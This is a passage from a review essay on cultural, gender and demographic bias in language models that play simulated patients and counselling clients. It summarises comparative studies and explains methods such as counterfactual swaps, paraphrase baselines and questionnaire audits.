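| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 98 | 85 | 67 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84 | 76 | 65 | 45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 89 | 80 | 73 | 71 |

Every judge did best in English. Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing two lines of a persona is not enough to adapt a simulated patient to another language, though they add that the weaker results in other languages may be due to the dialogues, the judges or both.

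The table helps somewhat in telling these apart, because all five judges read the same dialogues. GPT-4o mini got 92% of the Bengali pairs right, so the signs of severity must still have been mostly there. Llama got 45%, which is no better than guessing, and this probably reflects Llama's limits more than the patients. That leaves the smaller drop for the two large models to explain. For GPT-4o mini, the gap between English and Mandarin is six pairs out of 66, and the researchers did not test whether such gaps could be due to chance.

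The study didn't count somatic symptoms, so it can't show whether the Mandarin-speaking patients reported more of them. They may have had little room to do so, because each persona already listed the patient's symptoms in English. No clinician or native speaker checked the dialogues either. A simulated patient could keep the right level of severity in translation and still sound like an American speaking Hindi.

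### Idioms of distress

The contrast between East and West covers only a small part of how people express suffering. In *Depression across ethnic minority cultures*, Ahmed and Bhugra (2007) stress cultural differences in presentation but also note that somatic symptoms and idioms of distress can occur in any culture. Many such idioms fit neither side of the contrast. A Bengali speaker who calls their temper "hot", for example, is describing a mood in bodily terms.

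*Lost without translation* (Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) uses 247 phrases in 11 languages spoken in India. Most came from mental health professionals who recalled how patients answer a question about their mood. Each phrase expressed depression, normal mood, euphoric mania or dysphoric mania, in which the patient is agitated and irritable. The researchers ran the phrases through embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. A program then sorted the phrases into four groups by their numbers, and the researchers checked whether the groups matched the four moods.

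With the original phrases, the groups were almost unrelated to mood. Accuracy was 31% with a model made for Indian languages, not much above the 25% expected from guessing among four equal groups. It rose to 81% when bilingual psychiatrists first translated the phrases into English. Translating the psychiatrists' English into Chinese and using a Chinese embedding model raised it to 84%.

Shivaprakash and colleagues' conclusion that current models can't represent these moods directly from Indian languages is too broad for models that play patients. When Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the phrases instead of the psychiatrists, accuracy was 80%, so a general-purpose model could evidently interpret most of them well enough to preserve their mood in English. The embedding models may have grouped the phrases by language rather than by mood. But many of the phrases are fairly plain statements, such as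 "I've been feeling very upset", and a model that handles those might still misinterpret a proverb. For Nigerian Pidgin, *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) says that general models often fail to interpret the idioms and proverbs people use for emotional distress, but it presents this as background, not as a measured result.

Understanding a phrase is easier than using it. A simulated patient from Kolkata would have to use the idiom unprompted, at a point where a real patient might say it. If the persona lists "irritability" and "low mood", the model can most easily write a sentence about feeling irritable and low, in whichever language the prompt requires. The trainee would then not have to work out what a patient means by a hot temper.

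## Culture and the way simulated patients talk

Culture affects how a consultation runs as well as which symptoms patients mention. Patients differ in whether they wait to be asked or tell a long story, and in whether they question the doctor or agree and keep their doubts to themselves. A simulated patient could report the right symptoms but talk in a way more typical of patients from another country.

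### Real, acted and generated consultations

In the most detailed study of this, *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations*, Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) compared real consultations in India with acted ones and ones generated by a language model. They were interested in data for building software that writes up doctors' notes, but the comparison also shows how a model plays an Indian patient.

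The real consultations, collected by a healthcare provider, were in Telugu. The acted ones were in Hindi, with the clinicians' colleagues playing the patients. The researchers found no comparable collection of real American consultations, so they instead used one set of dialogues that health professionals had written from clinical notes and another that experts had created through role-play.

The researchers then had a model generate 160 consultations each in Hindi, Telugu and English. The Hindi and Telugu prompts asked for a natural conversation in an Indian clinic but gave no rules about how Indians talk. (The methods section names the model as Gemini 3.7 Flash and the appendix names it as GPT-5.1.)

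GPT-5.1 labelled each turn, for example by whether a patient answered only the question or said more. Two people who labelled ten conversations in each language mostly agreed with each other, though less on the patients' turns than on the doctors'. All figures in the table are percentages of turns or answers. The last column includes an older set of dialogues generated with GPT-3.5.

| | Real Telugu | Acted Hindi | Generated Telugu | Generated Hindi | US, written or acted | US, generated |
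|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor interrupts the patient | 23 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient runs on past the question | 59 | 48 | 8 | 14 | 22–24 | 16–27 |
| Patient agrees without asking anything | 72 | 64 | 15 | 17 | 18–21 | 20–26 |
| Patient answers with certainty | 32 | 38 | 79 | 74 | 58 | 82–85 |
| Patient says "sir", "doctor" or similar | 17 | 16 | 36 | 33 | 2 | 7–12 |
| Patient uses medical vocabulary | 13 | 16 | 34 | 28 | 24–28 | 32–36 |

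An interruption here is a turn in which the doctor cuts off or redirects a patient who is still telling their story. The interruption rate fell from 23% in the real consultations to 12% in the acted ones and about 0% in the generated ones. The real patients spoke Telugu and the acted ones Hindi, which may explain part of the drop between those two groups. Language can't explain the further drop in the generated consultations, because the model produced almost no interruptions in either language.

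Interruptions were also nearly absent from all the American dialogues, including those created by people. Without recordings from real American clinics, we cannot tell whether American doctors interrupt less or whether people leave interruptions out when they invent a consultation.

Real Telugu-speaking patients went beyond the question in 59% of their answers, compared with 8% for the generated patients. A trainee playing the doctor decides whether to interrupt, but has a reason to do so only if the patient keeps talking. A trainee who practised on these generated patients would therefore rarely have to steer a long story back to the chest pain.

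The generated Indian patients sounded more deferential than real ones but agreed less often. They addressed the doctor as "sir" or "doctor" about twice as often and thanked the doctor profusely. But only 15–17% of their turns expressed agreement without a question, compared with 72% of real patients' turns. They often asked for reassurance instead, sometimes right after thanking the doctor.

The models also misused other markers of Indian culture. Generated doctors sometimes called patients "brother", "sister" or "son" when the word did not fit the patient's sex or age. Some generated patients used formal, Sanskrit-based words for breathing and heartbeat where a real patient would use everyday ones.

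Shailya and colleagues conclude that the generated Indian consultations drifted towards American patterns, possibly because the model learned mostly from English-language and American material. The figures for agreement fit this explanation well. However, the generated Indian patients were even more certain than the patients in the American dialogues written by people, and they rambled even less. The generated American patients were also more certain than those in the human-written dialogues.

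This suggests that the model uses the same style of its own for patients from both countries. The American comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a dialogue written from a clinical note is likely to be tidy wherever the writer lives. Some of the style that seems American may therefore come from the scripting.

In a smaller exercise, the researchers requested a consultation in Hindi without mentioning India. The doctor began with a welcome and sympathy, and the patient described "intermittent" chest tightness in clinical terms. The researchers conclude that a prompt can be culturally biased even if it doesn't mention a culture. However, their evidence is a few excerpts, and prompts that did mention India produced many of the same faults.

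The method of generating the conversations also affected how the patients talked. A single prompt produced both sides of half the consultations, while separate agents played the doctor and the patient in the other half, a setup closer to how a simulated patient works in training. Indian patients sought reassurance about twice as often in the two-agent version (29–34% against 14–17%) and used even more forms of address.

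Among the generated Indian patients, women sought reassurance 14 percentage points more often than men, and their answers were certain 10 points less often. The generated doctors comforted women more and gave them fewer instructions. The American consultations showed the same tendencies, but the gaps were generally only 3 or 4 points.

In the real Telugu consultations, gender differences were small or reversed, with men seeking reassurance more often than women. The model therefore seems to have applied a stereotype of anxious women most strongly where the real data least supported it. Because a model played both patient and doctor, some of the simulated women's behaviour may have been a response to the simulated doctors' comforting.

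A simulator with only a doctor and a patient also leaves out relatives, so it can't reproduce a consultation in which a son answers for his father. Shailya and colleagues cite a study of how 109 physicians in four countries would communicate a diagnosis of leukaemia. Those in the United States more often told the patient directly, while those in India, Argentina and Brazil more often revealed it gradually or told a relative first.

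### The case of Omar

A simulated client can also bring up culture without being asked. In *Learning Through Simulation* (2025), counselling students at a public university in Texas practised with GPT-4o playing a client named Omar. The prompt described him as a 22-year-old "first-generation college student" with anxiety, racing thoughts and poor sleep, who feels pressure to succeed and doubts that he belongs in college. It did not mention a culture, religion or country of origin.

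The results are impressions from a few volunteers. The researchers invited 212 students, but only nine submitted transcripts of their sessions, and four of those joined a focus group afterwards.

Omar was articulate in all nine transcripts. He spoke in complete sentences, used no slang and rarely said "um" or "you know". He was also very agreeable, and one student called him "the world's most pleasant client". Another said it took just a few prompts to solve all his problems. Some students still found the conversation strikingly human.

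The transcripts suggest that the model was not culturally neutral, although the focus group described it as neutral unless the prompt specified a culture. Omar talked about how hard his parents had worked to get him to college, how proud they were and how much he feared disappointing them. He didn't want to tell them he was struggling. The researchers linked this to collectivist values and culturally influenced emotional restraint.

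The students may have been looking for more explicit signs of culture, such as a religious festival or a language spoken at home. Worry about duty to one's parents can easily pass for an ordinary student worry, especially if the reader also takes that duty for granted.

Much of Omar's story could be a fair reading of "first-generation college student". The phrase normally means a student's parents did not complete college, so Omar is close to the prompt when he says his parents never got to go. The prompt also includes pressure to succeed, and his family is an obvious source of it. A model could give the same parents to a student named Connor from a mining town.

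The name may have contributed as well. Omar is a common name in Arabic-speaking and Muslim families, among others, and the model may have associated it with immigrant parents and family duty. If so, the sacrifice and obligation would be a stereotype prompted by the name. Names can still cue stereotypes, though Lutz and colleagues found that models use less stereotyped language when given names than when given explicit ethnic labels.

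The study can't separate these explanations because every student used the same name and description. If the character were renamed Connor and still told the story of sacrifice, "first-generation" would probably be its source; if not, the name would be the more likely source.

The portrayal should also vary before it is called culturally sensitive. The researchers report that Omar was consistently torn between self-doubt and gratitude. That is believable for one person, but some first-generation students have parents who would rather they earned a wage, or who take little interest in college. If nine students each met this same version of Omar, they would learn about only one way of being the first in a family to attend college.

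Omar's restraint is also odd because he describes it but hardly shows it. He readily tells a stranger that he hides his troubles from his parents. A more reserved client might say that things at home are fine and ask about sleeping pills, and a student would then have to notice what the client was leaving out.

### Favourable ratings from counselling researchers

The categories used to analyse Omar come from an earlier and more favourable study, *A qualitative content analysis of ChatGPT's client simulation role-play* (Maurya, 2023), in which the researcher played the counsellor in ten sessions with ChatGPT. Maurya assessed how real and how consistent the client seemed, along with its feelings, empathy, self-awareness, goals and handling of culture. The eighth category was role-play confusion, in which the client starts acting as the counsellor. This became more likely as sessions went on.

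Maurya found the clients authentic and culturally sensitive, but at times "overly idealised". The Omar study dropped empathy because it is a quality to look for in counsellors. It also dropped role-play confusion because newer versions of ChatGPT had largely stopped confusing the roles.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Clients Speak Like Human Clients?*, wrote 12 fictional client scenarios and held sessions with GPT-4 through its voice feature. They rated its performance highly, including its realistic accounts of clients' problems and emotions and its culturally relevant descriptions. Twelve scenarios test a model's range much better than Omar's alone, and the result is good evidence that GPT-4 could work cultural detail into a coherent story.

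Beeson and four co-authors reached a similar conclusion in a pilot study published in the *Journal of Counselor Preparation and Supervision*. Master's students held 53-minute mock intake sessions with ChatGPT 4o's voice mode. Its responses had good to excellent fidelity to a typical client's on Maurya's eight dimensions, although some were formulaic and idealized.

These findings are less independent than they look, because Maurya co-authored both the Beeson pilot and the Omar study. They are also judgements of how plausible each case is, and a reader who shares a stereotype can't easily tell it from an accurate cultural description.

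The favourable and critical studies describe the clients in mostly the same way. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could tell a convincing story with fitting cultural details, and the complaints were mainly that they told it too smoothly and cooperatively.

### How feelings change during a session

Simulated clients can also differ from real ones in how their emotions develop. For *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 76 videos of cognitive behavioural therapy from public websites. They compared 58 of them with generated CACTUS sessions about the same kinds of problem, such as anxiety or low self-esteem, and repeated the comparison with ten different CACTUS samples.

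They measured emotion with a dictionary that scores words for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. To trace each speaker's emotional arc, they averaged the scores over a ten-word window that moved one word at a time through that speaker's part of the transcript.

After an emotional shift, the generated clients returned to their usual level of pleasantness faster than the real ones in all ten comparisons. Other differences were less consistent. Real clients varied significantly more in emotional intensity in six of the ten comparisons, but generated clients varied slightly more in pleasantness. The paper's conclusion that real sessions are more emotionally varied is based mainly on results for counsellors and whole conversations.

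The generated clients also resembled one another more than real clients did. The average correlation between the pleasantness arcs of two generated clients was 0.22, compared with 0.02 for two real clients. A correlation of 0.22 is weak, but it is consistent with the uniform symptoms in *The Average Patient*.

A dictionary can't detect irony or a long silence, and people whose therapy sessions appear on YouTube may not be typical clients. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also caution that their findings may not hold in other languages and cultures.

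A larger comparison, *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), covered ten collections of counselling dialogues and found that the direction of the error depends on the simulator. Its main reference was 1,300 English chats between help-seekers and trained peer supporters. Of those help-seekers, 95% began with negative feelings and 67% ended with positive ones.

In the generated collections, the share of clients who ended with positive feelings ranged from 7% to 88%. CACTUS reached 78%, and two others exceeded 80%. The researchers generated the set at the low end with separate agents for client and counsellor. In 57% of its conversations, the client's feelings stayed negative, neutral or positive throughout, compared with fewer than 1% of the real chats. Simulated clients can therefore be too unresponsive to help as well as too easy to cheer up.

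Gong and colleagues also measured how much a client's feelings depend on what the counsellor does. They sorted the client's distress into low, medium and high and calculated a quantity called conditional mutual information:

I(X; Y₂ | Y₁)

Y₁ is the client's distress before the counsellor speaks, Y₂ is the distress afterwards, and X is the counsellor's emotion or strategy, such as asking a question or offering a suggestion. The result measures, in bits, how much X helps to predict Y₂ once Y₁ is known. It is zero if the client would feel the same whatever the counsellor did.

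Client and counsellor can also seem to influence each other when both are just following the usual course of a session, from problems to hope, so the researchers adjusted for the stage of the conversation. After this adjustment, the counsellor's strategy provided 0.039 bits of information in the real chats and 0.007 in a set of conversations generated with GPT-4o. The counsellor's emotion provided 0.019 and 0.001 bits, respectively.

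These amounts are small even for people. Distinguishing three equally likely levels of distress takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so most of what determines a person's next feeling lies outside these categories. Still, the counsellor's emotion mattered significantly less in every generated collection than in the real chats.

Instructions could change the overall course of a session more easily than they could change this responsiveness. When the prompt described a more realistic recovery, GPT-4o's clients began to feel better 38% of the way through instead of 26%, compared with 56% in the real chats. Asking for a closer emotional link between the speakers raised responsiveness only from 0.001 to 0.002 bits. More detailed instructions also did little to improve responsiveness in three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

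How reserved someone is usually depends on who is listening, so a model that follows a schedule could misrepresent cultural restraint. It could play a guarded client as silent for five turns and have them open up from the sixth, however clumsy the counsellor had been.

None of this shows whether how emotions change during generated sessions is especially Western. Two of the ten collections were in Chinese, but the researchers translated them into English before labelling the emotions, and they advise caution when comparing languages.

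### A Western norm or a habit of models?

Simulated clients tend to explain their problems early, fully and in good sentences. This may partly reflect a Western norm, since talking openly about feelings is often described as one. If that were the whole explanation, simulated clients should at least resemble Western people playing clients.

In Germany, Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2025) compared 64 German-language chats in which a student played the client with 74 in which the open model Mixtral 8x7B did (*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*). Both sets of chats used the same case studies. The students devoted 59% of their sentences to exploring and clarifying the problem, compared with 45% for the model.

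The model disclosed the problem in its prompt more readily and moved on to solutions sooner. It also spent twice as much of the conversation on closing courtesies (12% versus 6%). Rudolph and colleagues noticed that the students asked more general questions than the model did. They suggest this may be because the model was trained to follow instructions.

The best evidence comes from *CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026), which compared clients in Japanese, English and Chinese. Trained counsellors played both roles in the Japanese chats, and the English sessions were filmed counselling demonstrations. A language model labelled what the client was doing in each utterance, and its labels agreed moderately well with those of two human annotators. The table shows the percentage of client utterances given each label. The Chinese column covers three collections, and the generated English clients are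 from CACTUS.

| | Japanese, played by people | English, played by people | Chinese, generated | English, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answer | 16.5 | 15.1 | 1.2–3.0 | 2.0 |
| Listening signal, such as "mm-hm" | 8.8 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Disclosure of deep feelings | 13.3 | 12.7 | 16.0–21.0 | 25.9 |
| Relief, hope or similar | 2.7 | 1.7 | 9.1–11.0 | 5.3 |
| Resistance to the counsellor | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
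| Request for advice | 1.3 | 1.0 | 5.4–12.8 | 0.4 |

The Japanese and English clients played by people were much more like each other than like the generated clients in either language. They gave short answers, made small sounds to show they were listening and disclosed deep feelings at nearly the same rate. Their utterances started short, grew longer as the session developed and shortened again towards the end, whereas generated clients tended to say the most at the beginning.

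These comparisons can mislead too. The human clients were playing parts, and Japanese and English-speaking counsellors may have similar ideas of what a client is like. The Japanese sessions were typed while the English ones were spoken, which could hide a real cultural difference or create a false one. The generated sessions were also much shorter, so their clients had less time to reveal things gradually.

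A fourth Chinese collection has dialogues about as long as the human ones and keeps the words of real counsellors, but a language model rewrote the clients' side to protect their privacy. Only 0.2% of the rewritten clients' utterances were listening signals, and 26% disclosed deep feelings. The pattern therefore probably comes from the model and not merely from short sessions or simulated counsellors.

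A single habit doesn't explain one row of the table, where generated Chinese clients often asked for advice and generated English ones almost never did. Culture is one possible reason, since a model may expect Chinese clients to treat a counsellor as an authority. But the collections also came from different prompts and source material, and the Japanese clients played by people asked for advice about as rarely as the English ones.

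Professionals make similar complaints about different simulated clients. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) had 15 counselling experts assess Japanese-language sessions in which Claude 3 Opus played the client. Comments described the clients as overly compliant and said their phrasing read like a translation. Experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) found another simulated client too agreeable and too grammatical for someone in distress. Sabour and colleagues also list excessive cooperation and weak resistance among the known faults of simulated clients.

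The evidence therefore points to a general tendency of models more than to a Western norm, though that tendency is still an inherited bias. The translated-sounding Japanese and the formal Hindi suggest that there is also a more specifically cultural bias.

A model's general habit can also affect some groups more than others. In the study by Shailya and colleagues, generated Telugu-speaking patients answered with certainty 47 percentage points more often than real ones, while the gap for American patients was 24 to 27 points. The model made everyone sound sure of themselves, but this changed the Telugu-speaking patients more because the real ones had been less certain to begin with. The difference between the two gaps might be smaller if the American comparison used recordings of real patients, who probably hesitate more than the patients in written dialogues.

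If a simulated Japanese client pours out her feelings in the first minute, the English-speaking clients in the same simulator probably disclose too much too soon as well. A designer who sees only the Japanese client may blame Western training text and add "reserved, as is common in Japan" to her persona. Correcting only her persona would leave the English-speaking clients disclosing too much and could make the two groups differ more than real clients do.

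## How bias is detected in simulated dialogues

Before correcting a simulated client that seems too open or too reserved, a designer needs to know what kind of error the simulator makes. Three properties are easy to confuse. A simulator is sensitive if it portrays groups differently, for example by having women apologize more than men. It is accurate if that difference matches the one between real women and men, and varied if its simulated women differ from one another as much as real women do.

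A simulator can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose real women with some illness average 12 on a distress scale and real men average 10, with individuals in both groups ranging from 2 to 24. A simulator that gives everyone about 11 is not sensitive to gender and is therefore inaccurate. One that gives women 16 and men 10 is sensitive but exaggerates the difference. One that gives every woman exactly 12 and every man exactly 10 has accurate averages but no variety within each group, so trainees would see only two levels of distress.

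Marked-word counts test sensitivity, comparisons of generated consultations with real ones test accuracy, and comparisons of patients with equal total scores test variety.

### The counterfactual swap

Researchers usually use a counterfactual swap to test how sensitive a model is to a persona's attributes. They change one attribute and compare the resulting dialogues. They have mostly used this test on AI systems that diagnose or advise patients, but it works the same way when the model plays the patient.

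The tester starts with a case that could plausibly belong to a patient from either group, then swaps the group while keeping the illness, history, job and complaint fixed. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of AI systems that rank emergency patients by urgency, excludes pregnancy and prostate complaints because swapping the patient's gender would make those cases implausible.

Next, the tester changes the attribute. The main swap in *EQUITRIAGE* changes the patient's gender and first name together. Another version changes only the gender, which produces "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and another changes only the name, from Keisha to Aaliyah, so the patient is still a woman. If changing only the name alters the output as much as changing the gender does, gender probably isn't the cause.

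The clinician's questions have to stay the same too, since a model playing the clinician may treat men and women differently. A fixed script prevents this. *The Average Patient* used one in its interviews, which also ensured that every symptom came up. But a script can't follow up on what the client says, so it will miss a bias that appears only under further questioning.

The tester runs many sessions with each version of the prompt, because the same version may produce a tearful client in one session and a composed one in the next.

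Coders then label the behaviour of interest without knowing which version they are reading. A coder who knows the speaker is a woman may label a sentence as nagging when they would label the same sentence from a man as a request. Software can replace names and pronouns with neutral ones, though a client may still reveal her gender by mentioning a maiden name.

Finally, the tester compares the two versions, counting sessions rather than individual remarks. An example shows why.

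### A worked example

A tester could simulate a married couple, Laura and Peter, in which one partner wants the other to do more housework. Laura has this complaint in 200 sessions. In another 200, the tester swaps the names and pronouns so that Peter has it. Blind coders decide which partner is the main demander in each session.

Laura is labeled the demander in 62% of the first 200 sessions, where she has the complaint. In the second 200, where Peter has the complaint, each partner is labeled the demander half the time. The partner with the complaint is therefore labeled the demander 12 percentage points more often when that partner is the wife.

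(Laura's own rate also falls by 12 points, but that is a coincidence. She has changed sides in the dispute, so her rate ought to fall. If gender made no difference, it would have fallen to 38%.)

The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 200) ≈ 0.049

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 10 points, so it runs from about 2 to 22. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, but the true difference could be trivial or very large. With only 20 sessions per version, the margin would be about 30 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 750 sessions per version.

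Counting remarks instead of sessions would make the result look far more precise than it is. If each session had 20 remarks, the tester would have 4,000 per version and a margin of about 2 points. But a partner who starts a session with demands will probably continue that way, so 20 remarks from one session provide much less information than 20 separate sessions. Similarly, all 400 sessions concern one quarrel about housework, so they can't show how the model handles quarrels about money or in-laws. To draw a conclusion about couples in general, the tester needs many cases and should calculate one difference for each.

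The result shows that the model is sensitive to gender in this case, but not that the portrayal is inaccurate. Laura and Peter behave much like the American couples in the 1993 study, in which wives demanded more than husbands only when the wife wanted the change. Portraying the two identically might therefore be less realistic. To find out, the tester would have to apply the same coding to real couples discussing similar complaints.

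### Separating gender from wording

A statistically significant difference may still have little to do with gender, because almost any edit to a prompt can change what a model does. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable.

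They therefore recommend comparing each swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same amount of text, because paraphrases that alter more text can change more answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about whether patients could manage at home in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%.

Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study that had found two Llama models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. When they used paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. All five involved a style full of exclamations and emphatic words, and none involved gender. Rerunning the original prompt, which measures only the model's own randomness, was not an adequate control. Of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, 14 had effects larger than that randomness, but 12 of those effects were no larger than the effect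 of a paraphrase.

The stricter test can still detect gender bias. When Qwen3 models had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse, changing the subject from a man to a woman consistently made them favour "nurse" more. The shift was so small that the larger model's final answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than with a paraphrase. A test that only counts changed answers could miss this bias. Testers should also record the direction and size of each change, because a stereotype shifts answers in one direction while paraphrases shift them in various directions.

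For Laura and Peter, the control would be more sets of 200 sessions in which Laura has the same complaint but words it differently. If one rewording cut her rate from 62% to 51%, the 12-point difference between Laura and Peter would be weak evidence of an effect of gender. The rewording must stay close to the original in meaning, since a paraphrase that made the complaint milder would change the complaint itself.

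Yang and colleagues' most sensitive measures use the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed set of answers. These measures don't apply to open conversation, so dialogue testers have to code behaviours instead, which creates another source of false alarms. A tester who codes 20 behaviours and uses the usual 5% threshold for each should expect one significant difference on average, even if the model treats men and women alike.

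### Comparing the difference with real people

To test accuracy, researchers need the same measurement from people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that answer surveys, changes one field of a respondent's profile, such as gender, and measures the average shift in the model's answers. It then divides the shift by the standard deviation of the same score among 263 human respondents. If changing the profile's gender from man to woman moves the model's score by 0.6 standard deviations, and real women and men differ by 0.2, the model's gender difference is three times the real one.

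A more common measure of effect size divides the average shift by how much the shifts vary from one profile to the next. This can mislead, because a model that shifts every respondent by the same tiny amount gets a very large value. With 100 profiles, the measure also averages about 0.09 even when the swap has no effect, because the model's answers vary between runs.

Even on a common scale, the differences between real women and men aren't quite comparable to those found by swapping a simulated patient's gender, because real women and men also differ in jobs, income and age, which the swap keeps fixed. A model could therefore be right about the effect of gender alone and still not match the overall gap between real women and men.

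### Keough's audit of 120 groups

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) tested accuracy for many groups at once. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 answered mental health questionnaires as members of 120 demographic groups, formed by combining five racial categories, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses. Each model answered 30 times per group in each of two formats, one written like a clinician's intake record and the other like a person's own description. This produced 28,800 sets of answers.

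The main comparison used the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts and has a maximum score of 24. The real averages came from a national health survey of American adults between 2005 and 2018. Keough prompted the models to give answers statistically likely for the group in the US population.

| Group | Real average | Simulated average | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.50 | 6.57 | 4.07 |
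| Women | 3.44 | 7.41 | 3.97 |
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | 4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | 3.77 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | 3.96 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | 3.92 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | 5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | 3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | 2.75 |

The simulated averages in the table exclude transgender personas because the survey has no comparison data for them. Every group's score was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high.

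Most of the simulated patients made sense individually. Keough checked those who scored at least 10, the usual threshold for moderate depression, against the diagnostic rule that someone with depression should report either low mood or loss of interest on more than half of the days. Only 257 of these 9,590 patients (2.68%) broke the rule. When Keough kept each patient's total score but redrew the individual answers at random, using the frequencies typical of that model and group, 10.4% broke it. The difference came from three of the models. GLM-4.7's patients broke the rule about as often as their randomized versions did.

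The population as a whole was much less realistic. Among the simulated patients who weren't transgender, 18.2% scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of real adults. None of these 14,400 sets of answers reached 20, the start of the range for severe depression, although about one real adult in 170 scores that high. A test of a clinical AI system that used these simulated patients would include too many with moderate depression and none with severe depression.

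The models also distorted some differences between groups:

- **Income.** The gap between low and high incomes grew from 2.02 points to 4.75. Part of this may be fair, because the low-income personas also said they were on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Compared with real low-income adults on Medicaid, their excess was 4.21 points instead of 5.48.
- **Race.** Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults in the survey, but scored 0.13 points lower in the simulation, which was not distinguishable from zero. The smaller gap between Hispanic and White adults also disappeared. Asian adults' lower scores remained.
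- **Gender.** Women scored 0.94 points higher than men in the survey and 0.84 points higher in the simulation, so the models nearly preserved this gap even though both averages were more than twice the real ones.

The pooled result for race doesn't show that the direction of the difference varied by model. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 gave Black personas slightly higher scores than White ones, while Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 gave them lower scores. Someone who used these simulated patients to study racial disparities could reach opposite conclusions depending on the model.

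Subtracting a fixed amount from each group's score would correct the averages but not the correlations between symptoms, which also differed by group, especially between income levels and between transgender and other personas.

Tests with transgender personas can also show that identity affects a model's scores without showing whether the scores are accurate. Simulated transgender women averaged 10.14 points, compared with 7.41 for other women, and transgender men averaged 9.93, compared with 6.57 for other men. All four models gave transgender personas higher scores, with increases from under one point to over six. Keough found no nationally representative American data to show whether any of these increases is realistic.

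Two runs of the same prompt on the same model fell into different severity categories about a third of the time. This is a strong reason to repeat sessions when swapping a patient's gender, since one simulated man and one simulated woman could easily differ by chance.

The models in Keough's audit filled in questionnaires and held no conversations, so the results can't show how a simulated patient would talk. The models saw only the names of the questionnaires and the number of items, not the wording of the questions. Keough chose cheaper models of the kind a high-volume simulator might have used in early 2026, and stronger models could behave differently.

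The size of the excess is also uncertain. Interviewers asked the questions in the 2005–2018 survey, and people may admit less to an interviewer than on a form. In the 2021–2023 survey, participants answered on a computer and depression scores were higher. Using that data reduces the excess by about a point but doesn't eliminate it for any group. The prompt also described a clinical screening, and patients at a clinic tend to be more depressed than the general public. Keough estimates that roughly half of the overall excess would remain in a comparison with ordinary primary-care patients. These problems affect the findings about race less, because an error that is equal for both groups cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other.

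### Simulated readers of discharge instructions

*Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and human answers about hospital discharge instructions. Ninety-six volunteers from the recruitment website Prolific read instructions written for someone else, then answered eight questions about the contents, such as whether they knew the names of all the medications, and two about how hard the text was to understand. A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered the same questions after being given one characteristic in the prompt, such as being female or having no college degree.

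The table shows how often the simulated answers matched those of the corresponding human group.

| Persona | Questions about the contents | Questions about difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 97% | 25% |
| Female | 44% | 38% |
| More education | 88% | 75% |
| Less education | 72% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 28% | 27% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represented women and less educated people less well. The gap between men and women on the contents of the instructions is striking, but it rests on only 32 comparisons per persona, from eight questions about each of four sets of instructions. The published percentages are consistent with 31 matches for the male persona and 14 for the female one. Difficulty apparently had only eight comparisons, so women's better result there amounts to one extra match.

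A match rate also doesn't identify what went wrong. The female persona may have misread the instructions, claimed to understand too little or claimed to understand too much. The rates don't show whether the male and female personas' answers differed by the right amount either, because each rate compares a persona only with its own group.

The model's answers were more uniform than people's. Some volunteers chose "I don't know" on the three factual questions that Ma and colleagues examined closely, but the model never did. 30% of the volunteers rated one long and difficult set of instructions somewhat or extremely difficult, while the model always rated it easy. A tester who used such personas to check whether instructions were clear would be falsely reassured, probably most often about the texts that real patients struggle with.

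### Variety within a group

Averages can't show whether members of a group are too alike. *The Average Patient* measures how alike they are by taking two patients with the same total score and adding up the differences between their answers to each question. For example, two people can both score 9 on the PHQ-9 if one answers 1 to all nine questions and the other answers 3 to three questions and 0 to the rest. Their answers differ by 2 points on three questions and by 1 point on six, so the distance between them is 12. Two patients who both answer 1 throughout have a distance of 0. The average distance over many pairs measures the group's variety, which can be compared with that of real people.

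The same calculation could be done separately for simulated women and men, or for patients from different countries, but it requires many distinct people in each group. Keough's audit can't be used for this because every member of a group had the same description, so the 30 runs of each description simulated the same person.

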